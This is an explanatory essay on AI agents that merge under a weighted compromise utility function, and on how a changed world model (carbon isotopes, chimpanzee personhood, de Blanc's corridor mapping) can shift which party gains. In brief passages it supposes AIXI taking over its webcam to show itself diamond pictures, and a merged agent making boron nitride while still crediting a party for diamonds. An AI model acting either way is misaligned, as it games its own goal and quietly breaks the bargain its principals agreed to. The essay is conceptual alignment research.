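# When a merged AI's world model changes: what happens to the terms of its compromise utility function

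## What does it mean for AI agents to merge under one utility function?

A merger of AI agents is a hypothetical arrangement in which two or more agents with different goals hand their resources to a single successor that acts for all of them. In the version that people discuss most, this successor (the merged agent) pursues a weighted sum of the goals of the original agents (the parties), called its compromise utility function. Each party contributes one term to the sum, multiplied by a fixed weight.

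The parties write their terms in the concepts they have when they merge. A party that wants diamonds, for example, relies on an idea of diamonds that belongs to its model of the world. But the merged agent will keep learning, and a capable learner sometimes replaces its world model instead of just adding to it. Little published work directly addresses who gains when that happens, or whether the original bargain survives. The relevant research is split between work on bargaining and joint decisions and work on what happens to a goal when the underlying world model changes. The bargaining research comes first here because it is hard to tell whether a bargain has broken without knowing what the parties agreed to.

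### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome so that an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability). The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas best and coconuts least, with those utilities set at 1 and 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a 50–50 gamble on a banana or a coconut, the strawberry has utility 0.5. If they would give up the strawberry for a gamble with only a slim chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut, its utility is close to 0.

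Because the endpoints were chosen arbitrarily, the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary too. Doubling all of agent A's utilities doesn't change A's preferences, but in a sum of two agents' utilities it gives A more influence over the merged agent, unless A's weight is also halved. A weight of one half therefore has no meaning until the parties have fixed both scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead choose scales that already include the weights, so the utilities can be added without weighting.

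### The merger proposal

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, starts with corporations. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm have aims of their own.

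Dai suggested that AIs could merge without the agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai guessed is much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. Later writers call the idea a "value handshake" and tend to present it as a way to avoid war. If both sides agree that one of them would win with 60% probability, they can instead build a successor that works for a 60–40 mix of their goals.

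The single check produces the savings, but it also creates a weakness, which Dai does not raise but which follows from the set-up. The parties verify only that the successor will maximise a certain formula, and once they have given up their assets, they may no longer be around to object. The formula contains words like "diamond", whose meaning may become unclear if the successor's world model changes.

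### Why a weighted sum

The usual justification comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper on ethics, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He showed that if each individual's evaluations and the moral evaluation all obey expected utility theory, and the moral evaluation favours one prospect over another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, then the moral evaluation must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

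In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a single agent that acts on behalf of several parties, which they call principals. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action given everything it has seen and done so far. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. When the parties share the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of some fixed weighted sum of their utility functions.

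The proof is mostly geometric. Each policy is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start and then stick with its choice, so it can reach every point on the straight line between them. The set of reachable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge, and at any point on that edge one can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights on A's and B's utilities.

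This picture gives no reason to prefer one point on the edge over another. The parties have to choose one by bargaining or by comparing their strength, and the weights are then whatever numbers make the merged agent choose that outcome. The parties could also bargain over the weights directly. Critch (2017) imagines this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, but rejects fixed weights for parties whose beliefs differ, because such parties do better with weights that shift as evidence comes in. Either way, the weights result from a deal and are only as fair as that deal.

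Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a lot stays fixed. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to an AI serving all of humanity. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI around what people would want on reflection.) The post argues that combining preferences in any way other than the theorem's risks a choice that is bad for everyone. After a commenter objected that the post took a fixed collection of agents with fixed preferences for granted, the author added a note conceding the assumption. Critch and Russell's version has a stricter condition. The parties must have "the same beliefs", which means that their models, including the list of possible states of the world, agree on everything except the utility functions. A merged agent that later discards that list is outside the theorem, though this is an inference from their definitions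 and the paper does not discuss it.

### The party that refuses

Less than two months after proposing the merger, Dai found a case in which it fails. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They have a reason to cooperate because, although they cannot both succeed, they could both fail by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each.

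A successor that maximizes the equally weighted sum of the two functions may pursue only one party's goal. For example, it might have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip threshold if it tried for that, and an 85% chance with staples (the percentages are illustrative, not Dai's). Paperclips then score 0.45 and staples 0.425, so the successor puts all its resources into paperclips and the staple party gets nothing. If the parties knew these odds beforehand, the staple party would refuse to merge. Dai's view was that it should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success by its own estimate.

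Adjusting the weights doesn't help. Raising the staple weight changes nothing until about 0.514, where the two options tie. Above that, the successor puts everything into staples and the other party withdraws. Both parties might accept a coin toss between the two projects, but an agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a toss-up between two options above both of them. Here it would score the toss at 0.4375, between its scores for the two projects. In the picture above, the coin toss lies in the middle of a flat stretch of the upper edge, and the agent could choose it only at weights that make both ends of the stretch equally good.

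Commenters under the post on Harsanyi's theorem discussed a variant with a 90% threshold and a 30% chance for each side in a fight. One proposed remedy was to toss a coin before the merger and let the result determine which utility function the successor gets. Each party then has the expected utility it bargained for, and the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Another commenter agreed that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the successor doesn't embody the compromise the parties worked out. That seems right as a description, though it is less clear that the parties should care. Oddly, the remedy also means that a new world model can't upset the bargain between terms, because only one party's term is left after the toss.

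### What an ontology is

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, which a world model supplies. An ontology is the set of things and states that exist according to a world model, together with the rules for how they change and how an agent observes them.

Suppose a household robot's model contains one kettle with two states, cold and hot. A minute with the switch on takes the kettle from cold to hot, and an hour with the switch off takes it back. A lamp on the lid lights up 95% of the time when the kettle is hot and never when it is cold. These states and rules make up the whole ontology. The goal "keep the kettle hot" assigns 1 to the hot state and 0 to the cold state.

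Then the robot gets a better model, in which the kettle has a temperature in degrees. This model predicts the lamp more accurately and has no state called "hot". The old goal doesn't determine whether 71 degrees should count as hot, because it assigns numbers to two states that the new model does not contain. An ontological shift is the replacement of one ontology by another, so that old terms need a new meaning. A reading of an old term is a particular answer to what it now refers to, such as "hot means above 80 degrees".

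Critch and Russell's formalism has the same parts. They describe each party's view of the world by a set of possible states, the probabilities that one state follows another given the agent's action, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. The party's utility function takes sequences of those states as its input, so it is undefined for any sequence that includes a state outside that set.

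### Could AI agents do this?

No AI systems have yet merged in this sense, and today's leading systems do not contain an explicit utility function that one could copy and add to another system's. They are large neural networks. Whatever goals they have are implicit in billions of trained parameters, and researchers disagree about how well the concept of goals applies to them.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out a simple argument, inspired by earlier writing of Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that we should expect artificial general intelligence to behave as if it maximised expected utility. But an agent can behave this way without containing a formula that another agent could inspect, and Dai's easy one-time check requires such a formula.

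Dai has given three replies to the objection in later discussions. First, an AI that improves itself may well end up with an explicit representation of its values, since this would make it less vulnerable to drift and manipulation and would make coordination easier. Second, if that doesn't happen, two AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and have the successor optimise a weighted average of the outputs. Third, agents without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. The third reply is the most robust because it assumes the least, but the theorem no longer applies, so a weighted sum is not guaranteed to describe the result.

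Such a successor would probably still have trouble with changing concepts. A learned sense of "diamond" can fail under a new world model as easily as a written definition can, and the parties would find the failure harder to notice. With an explicit weighted sum, one can see what goes wrong and quantify it.

### Diamonds and staples

Take two parties and 100 units of resource. Party A wants diamond and party B wants staples. One unit of resource makes one item of either kind. Each party's utility is the square root of the number of its items, and each weight is one half, so with d diamonds and s staples the merged agent maximises

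0.5 × √d + 0.5 × √s, where d + s = 100.

This toy example has no published source. Its square root gives diminishing returns, so the first diamond adds 1 to A's utility, the second adds 0.41 and the hundredth only 0.05. A merged agent with these terms would rather make the first staple than the hundredth diamond, so it divides the resource. If utility were simply the number of items, every division would score 50, and the slightest difference in the weights would send the whole resource to one side, which is Dai's problem again.

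The best division is 50 diamonds and 50 staples. Each party then has a utility of √50, about 7.07, and the weighted sum is also 7.07. A 60–40 division scores 7.04, and giving everything to one party scores 5. Both parties have good reason to sign, because if they fought instead, with even odds of taking all 100 units and no damage, each could expect a utility of only 5.

Other weights produce other bargains. The ratio of the weights equals the ratio of the square roots of the amounts, so if A were the stronger party and the two had agreed on 60 diamonds and 40 staples, A would need a weight of about 0.55. A weight of 0.60 would give A about 69 diamonds. The weight in the contract therefore depends on the shape of the utility functions as well as on the deal, and changing the shape of a term without changing its weight will change who gets what.

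The variable d is a count of diamonds, so it depends on what the agent doing the counting classifies as a diamond. On the day of the merger, A and the merged agent both have diamonds in their ontologies and classify the same things as diamonds. A's 7.07 is correct for as long as that holds.

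## How can a new world model split, empty or redefine a term?

A new world model can split, empty or redefine a term, and each change can end the agreement between party A and the merged agent on what counts as a diamond. The model splits a term when one old category turns out to contain several kinds of thing. It empties a term when nothing in the new ontology fits the old description. It redefines a term when the boundary moves and things that used to lie outside become borderline cases. This grouping is a convenience, not an established taxonomy. Pärnpuu's master's thesis in philosophy, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), divides the same problem into more parts and argues that they need different solutions.

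Most of the examples come from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. It describes a single agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a deliberately simple example because the amount of it seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If even this goal loses its clear meaning under a new world model, vaguer goals probably will too. The article doesn't discuss mergers, so the applications to parties and their terms below are inferences.

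### Splitting: which carbon counts?

Suppose the parties merge when they know about atoms but not about what is inside them, so carbon is a basic ingredient of their ontology. Later the merged agent discovers that atoms have nuclei of protons and neutrons, and that carbon comes in several isotopes, which have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-12, with six neutrons, and carbon-14, with eight, form the same chemical bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier. Does a diamond made of carbon-14 count towards A's total?

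A's term could be read as covering both isotopes, as covering only carbon-12, or perhaps as counting a carbon-14 diamond as half a diamond. All of these readings are consistent with everything A put into the contract, since A had no way to express the difference.

Learning more physics can make the choice clearer without settling it. Half of any quantity of carbon-14 decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so a diamond made of it would gradually stop being diamond. A would presumably exclude these diamonds if it wanted diamonds that last, and include them if it wanted as many as possible by next year. But the term only counts diamonds, and a pure diamond maximiser may have no further reason for wanting them.

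Arbital suggests treating separately the easier question of how an agent would attach "carbon" to carbon-12 if no other isotope existed. The old term would then have one obvious successor, and the agent would only need to find it in the new model. Pärnpuu calls such a link a bridge law, a term from the philosophy of science for a connection between a category in an old theory and one in a new theory, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Where a bridge law exists, a goal can carry over to the new model fairly easily. This is harder when one category corresponds to several at a lower level. Pain, for example, may be one physical state in a human and a different one in a chimpanzee. An agent with the goal of reducing pain would face the carbon-14 question many times once it modelled nervous systems in detail.

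### Redefinition: is a chimpanzee a person?

Suppose one party's term is the number of persons who are doing well. In its original ontology, a person is a single indivisible thing. Then the merged agent learns how minds work and describes them as arrangements of parts, such as brain regions of various sizes and abilities like planning, empathy and language. "Person" is no longer a basic category, so the agent has to restate the term as some combination of these parts.

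Any restatement also determines whether chimpanzees are included, even if its author was thinking only of humans. Chimpanzee brains have an architecture like ours but a smaller frontal cortex, and chimpanzees can plan and empathise but don't have recursive language (the ability to build sentences inside sentences). They would therefore be included under a definition that requires only planning and empathy, but not under one that requires recursive language.

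Arbital treats the chimpanzee and carbon-14 cases as exactly analogous, which is right for a single agent, but in a merger they can affect a party differently. Carbon-14 was inside the old category, so a narrow reading takes something away from the party, whereas chimpanzees were outside theirs, so a wide reading gives the merged agent a new and possibly easier way to raise that party's score.

### Why a reading is a value judgement

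Suppose two agents know everything about chimpanzee brains, but only one counts chimpanzees as persons. They differ over how much to care about a creature with such a brain, and neither is mistaken about chimpanzees. If they disagreed about the size of the frontal cortex, a measurement could show who was wrong. No measurement can show which reading of "person" is right, so a merged agent can't discover the right reading the way it discovered the nucleus.

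If A has many motives, there is plausibly a fact about what it would have decided on learning about isotopes, and the merged agent could try to predict it. That decision would still be a value judgement, made by A. If A is very simple, there may be no such fact, or the decision may depend on how someone explains isotopes to it. The merged agent would then be adding something new to the goal.

### Emptying: the agent that wanted fundamental carbon

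Arbital's main example of a term that empties involves AIXI, a theoretical agent whose computing power far exceeds the size of its environment. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to what it senses. These hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds in them. One can only give AIXI goals about its own sensory input. If its goal were to see diamonds, it could seize control of its webcam and show itself pictures of them.

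A variant called AIXI-atomic avoids this by restricting its hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, with physics roughly as it stood in 1900. Each carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it bonds to, and it is part of a diamond if that list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. Since every hypothesis has this format, the agent can count the diamonds in any future it considers. It gives each universe a probability, revises the probabilities as sensory data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond over some finite period.

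Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, but AIXI-atomic's list of possible universes includes none where this is true. When the agent sees the results of nuclear experiments, it can't conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons. It has to find the simplest purely atomic universe that would produce the same data. The best candidate is a universe containing an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what reaches the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its behaviour is hard to predict, but it has no reason to make the diamonds its designers wanted.

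The article also describes the same agent in a second way. Giving probability 0 to every universe made of quarks produces exactly the same behaviour as believing in such universes and assigning the same utility to everything that happens in them. So one can treat AIXI-atomic as an agent that has sensible beliefs but cares only about fundamental carbon, meaning carbon with no parts.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one in a billion to living in a universe with fundamental carbon. One action makes a million ordinary diamonds, and another makes a single fundamental diamond if the improbable universe is real. Ordinary diamonds are worth nothing to this agent, so the first action scores 0 and the second scores 0.000000001. The agent takes the second, and would do so even if the probability were a billion times smaller, because no other part of its goal competes. In a merged agent the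 other parties' terms do compete, so a term that depends on such an improbable universe would have almost no influence.

Other terms can empty more completely. Pärnpuu uses the label "warrantless goals" for cases such as a system that has to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Carbon at least has a close successor in the new physics, and it would be common sense to switch to it at once. His example of a devout Christian who stops believing in God falls somewhere between these cases. She may keep the goal of helping the poor for new reasons, while other goals lose their point.

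Whether a discovery empties a term can depend on how the term is read. If A's term means "carbon atoms, which have no parts", the discovery of the nucleus empties it. If it means "whatever we have been calling carbon", the agent has only learned more about carbon. A party that has never imagined atoms with parts wouldn't think to specify which it meant.

### Does such an agent ever leave its ontology?

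One objection to this framing is that an agent whose beliefs and goals share one ontology can never abandon it. If the probabilities and the utility function cover the same list of possible worlds, no observation can take the agent outside that list. The agent will either become more and more confused or, if the list is rich enough, find some arrangement of the old ontology's elements that reproduces what it observes. In both cases the utility function applies as before, so the agent faces no crisis, though its designers may dislike the result.

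The objection is correct for agents designed like AIXI-atomic. AIXI-atomic's utility function assigns a number to every outcome the agent meets, so by the definition used here, no ontological shift has taken place, and the agent would notice nothing wrong.

It doesn't protect the bargain, though. A party that would have gone on chasing fundamental carbon has no complaint about a merged agent that does so, but one that would have reinterpreted carbon as a six-proton nucleus gets next to nothing, even though the agent still follows exactly the formula that party checked before the merger. The condition that beliefs and goals share one ontology is also harder to meet after a merger, because the merged agent has several parties' goals but only one set of beliefs. If the parties' ontologies differed when they merged, its beliefs cannot match all of them.

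Keeping the old ontology also has drawbacks. Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc with first defining the problem in 2011 and quotes him as writing that an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent". Parties that merge for efficiency would be unlikely to choose a successor that explains every quantum experiment in terms of a giant computer.

A commenter under the Arbital article raised a different doubt, suggesting that the problem is an artifact of the toy example. The commenter argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write its definition into the agent's model by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. An agent that learned a concept from experience could use the same learning process to find it again under new physics. Six months later, the commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have independently come up with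 the same response.

This is a good reply to AIXI-atomic, and a learned concept of diamond would probably survive the discovery of the nucleus. It helps less with carbon-14. Any examples the agent learned "diamond" from date from before anyone distinguished isotopes, so they can't show whether carbon-14 counts. The learning process would still return an answer, but the answer would depend on how the process happens to generalise, which the parties didn't bargain over.

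### New concepts without new physics

A merged agent can run into these problems without overturning physics. A realistic agent couldn't model the world atom by atom. In Arbital's example, it would represent an aeroplane by its wings when doing aerodynamics and by its atoms only when doing chemistry. The agent will keep looking for more efficient ways to represent things, and according to the article, it will probably find a better way to represent diamonds long before it makes a discovery about what diamonds are.

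Suppose the merged agent runs factories and finds that it can plan faster with a single category, "very hard crystal", which covers both diamond and cubic boron nitride, a synthetic material that industry also uses for cutting and grinding. It has learned nothing new about either material. But if its plans now count hard crystals, A's term can only attach to a category wider than diamond.

An agent that maximises diamonds has a reason to track them separately, since its score depends on the count. The danger of losing a distinction is therefore smaller for an explicit utility function than for a learned system, where nobody has written down which distinctions matter. Even with an explicit function, keeping A's distinctions takes computation that the merged agent could use for other things, so it has to decide how accurately to evaluate A's term.

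### Refinement and expansion

Economists and philosophers study a related problem called "growing awareness", in which a decision maker becomes aware of possibilities they had not considered. They commonly distinguish refinement, which divides old possibilities into finer ones, from expansion, which adds new ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) formalizes refinement as a richer collection of events on the same set of states, and expansion as a larger set of states. For the household robot with the kettle, learning that "hot" can mean simmering or boiling is refinement, and learning that the kettle can crack is expansion.

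The standard model comes from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), which defines a state as a full list of which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. If the decision maker discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, including the original four. This is called expansion. If they discover a third act instead, each of the four states splits into two, making eight. This is called refinement. One of the paper's examples of a new consequence is syphilis, which Europeans first encountered after the discovery of the New World. Its examples of new acts include the nuclear chain reaction, a new way to produce the already familiar consequences of electricity and explosions.

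Their rule for beliefs, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. If two old states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the new states have a total probability of 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which is still a ratio of three to two. For utilities, they assume that the decision maker ranks gambles over the old consequences as before, so the old utility function stays the same and a new consequence only extends it. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), the same assumption is implicit in work on games where some players are unaware of certain possibilities.

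That offers only limited reassurance for a bargain, because refinement in this model divides states, never consequences. In the carbon-14 case, the valued thing itself, diamond, comes in two kinds. One could fit this into the model by declaring that the old consequence was always "carbon-12 diamond" and that "carbon-14 diamond" is new, but that already picks a reading of the old term. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended the approach to decision makers who expect to learn of things they can't yet imagine, and assigned a utility to those unknown consequences. This might give parties something to bargain over in advance, though it wouldn't help them divide an old consequence.

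Emptying a term is neither refinement nor expansion, and its closest match in Karni and Vierø's model is the discovery that an act can't have a consequence the decision maker thought possible. The states in which the act has that consequence then get probability 0, and the utility function doesn't change. A term for fundamental carbon would likewise keep its old value but apply to nothing.

Philosophers have mostly argued about how an agent should revise its beliefs when it gains new concepts, which doesn't settle how a merged agent should value a carbon-14 diamond. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who cares only about eradicating weeds and pests. She is deciding whether to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, but hasn't considered that the moth might itself become a pest. They explicitly take an agent's basic values as given, which causes no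 problem here because "pest" means the same thing before and after she learns about moths. Their article *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) examines whether the usual conservative approach to learning extends to new concepts, and an abstract for a talk on their joint work at Stockholm University describes keeping the old relative probabilities as "not generally fitting". In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends ordinary Bayesianism and what she calls the refinement view.

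The closest parallel in this debate is *Awareness revision and belief extension*, in which Roussos (2024) separates revising an agent's set of possibilities from extending its beliefs to them. He argues that we need a theory of the first step before proposing a rule for the second. The same order seems right for utilities, because an agent has to settle which new outcomes correspond to "diamond" before it can apply any rule about preserving the value of diamonds.

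*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) allows outcomes to split. Under its rule for utilities, outcomes that survive the change keep their old values, except that the agent may multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant. The rule doesn't cover new outcomes, so if "diamond" splits into two, it doesn't determine the value of either one.

He also defines a stricter "classical" case, in which the utility of a coarse outcome is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a diamond was worth 1, and 90% of diamonds are carbon-12 and 10% carbon-14 (figures chosen for easy arithmetic). Then 0.9 times the value of the first kind plus 0.1 times the value of the second must equal 1. This condition allows both kinds to be worth 1, but it also allows carbon-12 to be worth about 1.11 and carbon-14 nothing, or carbon-14 to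 be worth 10 and carbon-12 nothing. Dietrich doubts that this case is realistic, since an agent able to evaluate the finer outcomes would presumably have had them in mind already.

The averages cause a further problem when the agent controls the mix. Suppose A values diamond at 1 and boron nitride at 0, and 70% of the crystals in the merged agent's new category, "hard crystal", are diamonds. The classical value of a hard crystal to A is then 0.7. If boron nitride is cheaper to make, an agent that plans in terms of hard crystals alone will make only boron nitride and still credit A with 0.7 for each crystal. The problem could be worse without the classical condition, because Dietrich's weaker rules allow a merged category to be worth more than either of its parts.

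Dietrich also shows that choosing the right units at the start doesn't always avoid the rescaling. Rescaling is harmless for a single agent, but rescaling a term in a merged agent's sum has the same effect as changing its weight. A merged agent that applied his rule to each term separately could therefore shift the balance between the parties without violating his theory.

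## How can one agent's goal be carried into a new world model?

A single agent with one goal has no balance between parties to upset, so its case isolates the translation problem. Like the robot with the kettle, the agent has a utility function that covers only its old model's states, and it needs utilities for the new model's states before it can plan. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a procedure for assigning them and tried it on a small example.

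De Blanc rejects giving the agent a goal about its own sensory input, like AIXI's, because such an agent may tamper with the input.

### Mapping each new state back to old ones

De Blanc's map, φ (phi), runs from the new model to the old one. Given a new state, it returns the old states that might correspond to it, each with a probability. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

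new utility of state s = sum over old states o of φ(o given s) × old utility of o.

Suppose the household robot matched a kettle at 71 degrees to "hot" with probability 0.7 and to "cold" with probability 0.3. The kettle's utility would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A map in the other direction, from old states to new ones, could miss some new states and leave them without a utility.

This form has two consequences that de Blanc does not draw out. Each new state's utility is an average of old utilities, so no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. If ordinary diamonds had the highest old utility, 1, a carbon-14 diamond couldn't be worth 10, although Dietrich's classical condition would allow it. Every new state also gets a utility, even when nothing in the new model resembles the old goal. An agent looking for the sister of someone who has no sister would end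 up with a full set of utilities and no warning that the sister doesn't exist.

### How the agent chooses the map

De Blanc considers only models with a finite list of states, which the agent can't see directly. These models have the same parts as the household robot's ontology. One table per action holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and another table holds the probabilities of each sensor reading. The old and new models must use the same actions and sensor readings.

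The map φ should depend only on these tables, not on the states' names. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names, φ should match each state to its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. The second condition matters more, because two decent models of the same world should resemble each other.

De Blanc measures how well a map fits using bisimulation, an idea from computer science in which each of two systems can simulate the other. This requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. To predict what a step to the right will do in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with φ, make the move there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the result matches the new model's direct prediction. The same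 should hold when the new model simulates the old one, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures disagreement between a true probability distribution P and an approximation Q. To calculate it, one divides P's probability for each outcome by Q's, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the probabilities in P as weights. The divergence is zero when the distributions match and infinite when Q gives zero probability to something that can happen. If a coin is fair but a model gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits with logarithms to base 2. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time and the model gives heads a 50% chance, the divergence is only 0.53 bits.

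De Blanc always treats a model's own table as the true distribution and the detour as the approximation. He adds up the divergences over every state, every action and both directions, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. (In the printed formula, the two sensor comparisons contain an extra translation step that the sizes of the matrices do not allow, so the verbal description is the one to follow.)

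In a discussion thread titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had picked this measure, given that it isn't symmetrical, and whether an AI that used it might change ontologies erratically. The paper doesn't defend the choice. But the asymmetry is less of a concern because the total includes both directions, so swapping the old and new models, along with the two maps, leaves the total unchanged.

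### The corridor with a fifth square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it walks into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, which has utility 1, while the other squares have utility 0.

Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks the most plausible translation of the goal is still the right end. With some stretching, he would also accept the square one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. He would find any other answer counterintuitive.

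His program searched for the maps by hill climbing. It started from random numbers, changed them a little at a time, and kept the changes that reduced the total mismatch. Such a search stops when no small change helps, which may happen far from the best solution. The program found several of these stopping points, or local optima, and de Blanc reports the best result from ten runs. Its φ, with each column showing where one new square goes, was:

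| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map exactly because each has a unique sensor reading. In each model, only one square produces the reading "right end", so if φ matched new square 5 to anything other than old square 4, the old model would predict the wrong reading there and the divergence would rise. The interior squares all produce the same reading, so their matches depend on how the agent moves. The new middle square is two steps from either end, a position that doesn't exist in the old corridor, and φ splits it almost evenly between the two old interior squares.

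The translated goal gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, as de Blanc hoped. The split in the middle does not affect this goal, because both old interior squares had utility 0. But it would affect an agent that wanted to stand on old square 2, which by the same matrix would value new square 2 at 1 and the middle square at 0.503. The paper does not work through this case.

De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this is generous for the new model's middle square. An agent that starts there and translates to the old model and back has a probability of only 0.276 of returning to the middle square, and probabilities of 0.360 and 0.355 of ending up on its two neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable because the new model has five squares and the old one has four. Summed over the five starting squares, the probabilities of returning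 to the start can be at most 4, and in the published result they add up to about 3.7.

The detour also predicts badly from the middle square. One step to the right should take the agent to new square 4 for certain, but multiplying out the published matrices shows that the detour gives this outcome a probability of only 0.36. It puts about 0.50 on the right end, because the old corridor is one square shorter. So this map is rough, though it is the best the program found. The goal carried over cleanly partly because it was on a square that the sensors identify.

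### What de Blanc leaves open

De Blanc offers the method to start a discussion. He calls it ad hoc, says it works only for a certain class of models, and warns that large models would take too much computation. It does not cover changes to the agent's sensors or motors, pairs of models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models, and he leaves these cases to others. A merged agent would probably face the first case as soon as it was formed, since it would take over every party's cameras and machines.

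A less obvious difficulty is that the search can stop at different local optima, so the translated goal may depend on the random numbers the search started from, which have nothing to do with what the agent wanted. Engineers can reduce this dependence by running the search more times. In a corridor with two parties, though, the stopping point could also determine which of them does better.

De Blanc suggests that programmers could write the utility function for one model they understand and have it translated automatically into a whole family of other models before they switch the agent on. Starting with a complete utility function would appeal to parties who want to check everything before a merger, but the method covers only the models they can already describe. Pärnpuu regards changes in a model's granularity (how finely it divides things) as one broad class within the larger problem.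 The corridor, which goes from four squares to five, is an easy case in that class, and the discovery of the nucleus was a bigger change than that.

One reader in the discussion thread called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical questions. The criticism is fair if the algorithm is supposed to decide what the agent should value. An algorithm is more useful for finding correspondences between the old and new world models, though there can be several equally good ones.

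### When several translations fit equally well

A toy world, not taken from the paper, has two rooms, X and Y. The only action moves the agent to the other room, and both rooms produce the same sensor reading. The agent wants to be in X. Its new model also has two rooms, P and Q, which work in the same way. Matching X to P and matching X to Q both give a mismatch of zero. De Blanc deliberately made his criterion ignore names, so it can't distinguish the two matches, even though they produce opposite goals.

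Research on interpretable machine learning has run into the same ambiguity. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a translation between "English" and "Latin" concepts that meets all the formal requirements even though the Latin concepts have the opposite meanings. The Latin word for "one" corresponds to zero, and the word for "nothing" corresponds to one. The remedy uses a probe, a simple test for which internal signal goes with which concept. The probe finds the closest match, and the labels are then swapped. This works because someone already knows what the English concepts mean.

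Thomas Colthurst, who critiqued de Blanc's paper in 2013, thought an agent would rarely have to construct φ from nothing, because the evidence that leads it to adopt a new model usually suggests the correspondence too. Special relativity, for example, replaced unlimited velocities with velocities up to the speed of light, and it also described how velocities combine. In the two-room world, an agent that remembered being in X when it adopted the new model, and could tell that it was now in P, could match X to P. De Blanc's criterion has no way to use such a memory.

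A more recent theory, *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models an agent's experience as a string of symbols and its concepts as further strings, which together must meet a strict reversibility requirement. It aims to explain why concepts split, merge and change names as explanations improve. Agents who share a world can align a concept by passing on a small "seed" that grows into the intended concept, without listing every instance. Perhaps a party could give its successor such a seed for "diamond", much as researchers on "natural latents" hope to find concepts that different models share. But the resulting concept would have to either include or exclude carbon-14, and the party may never have decided which.

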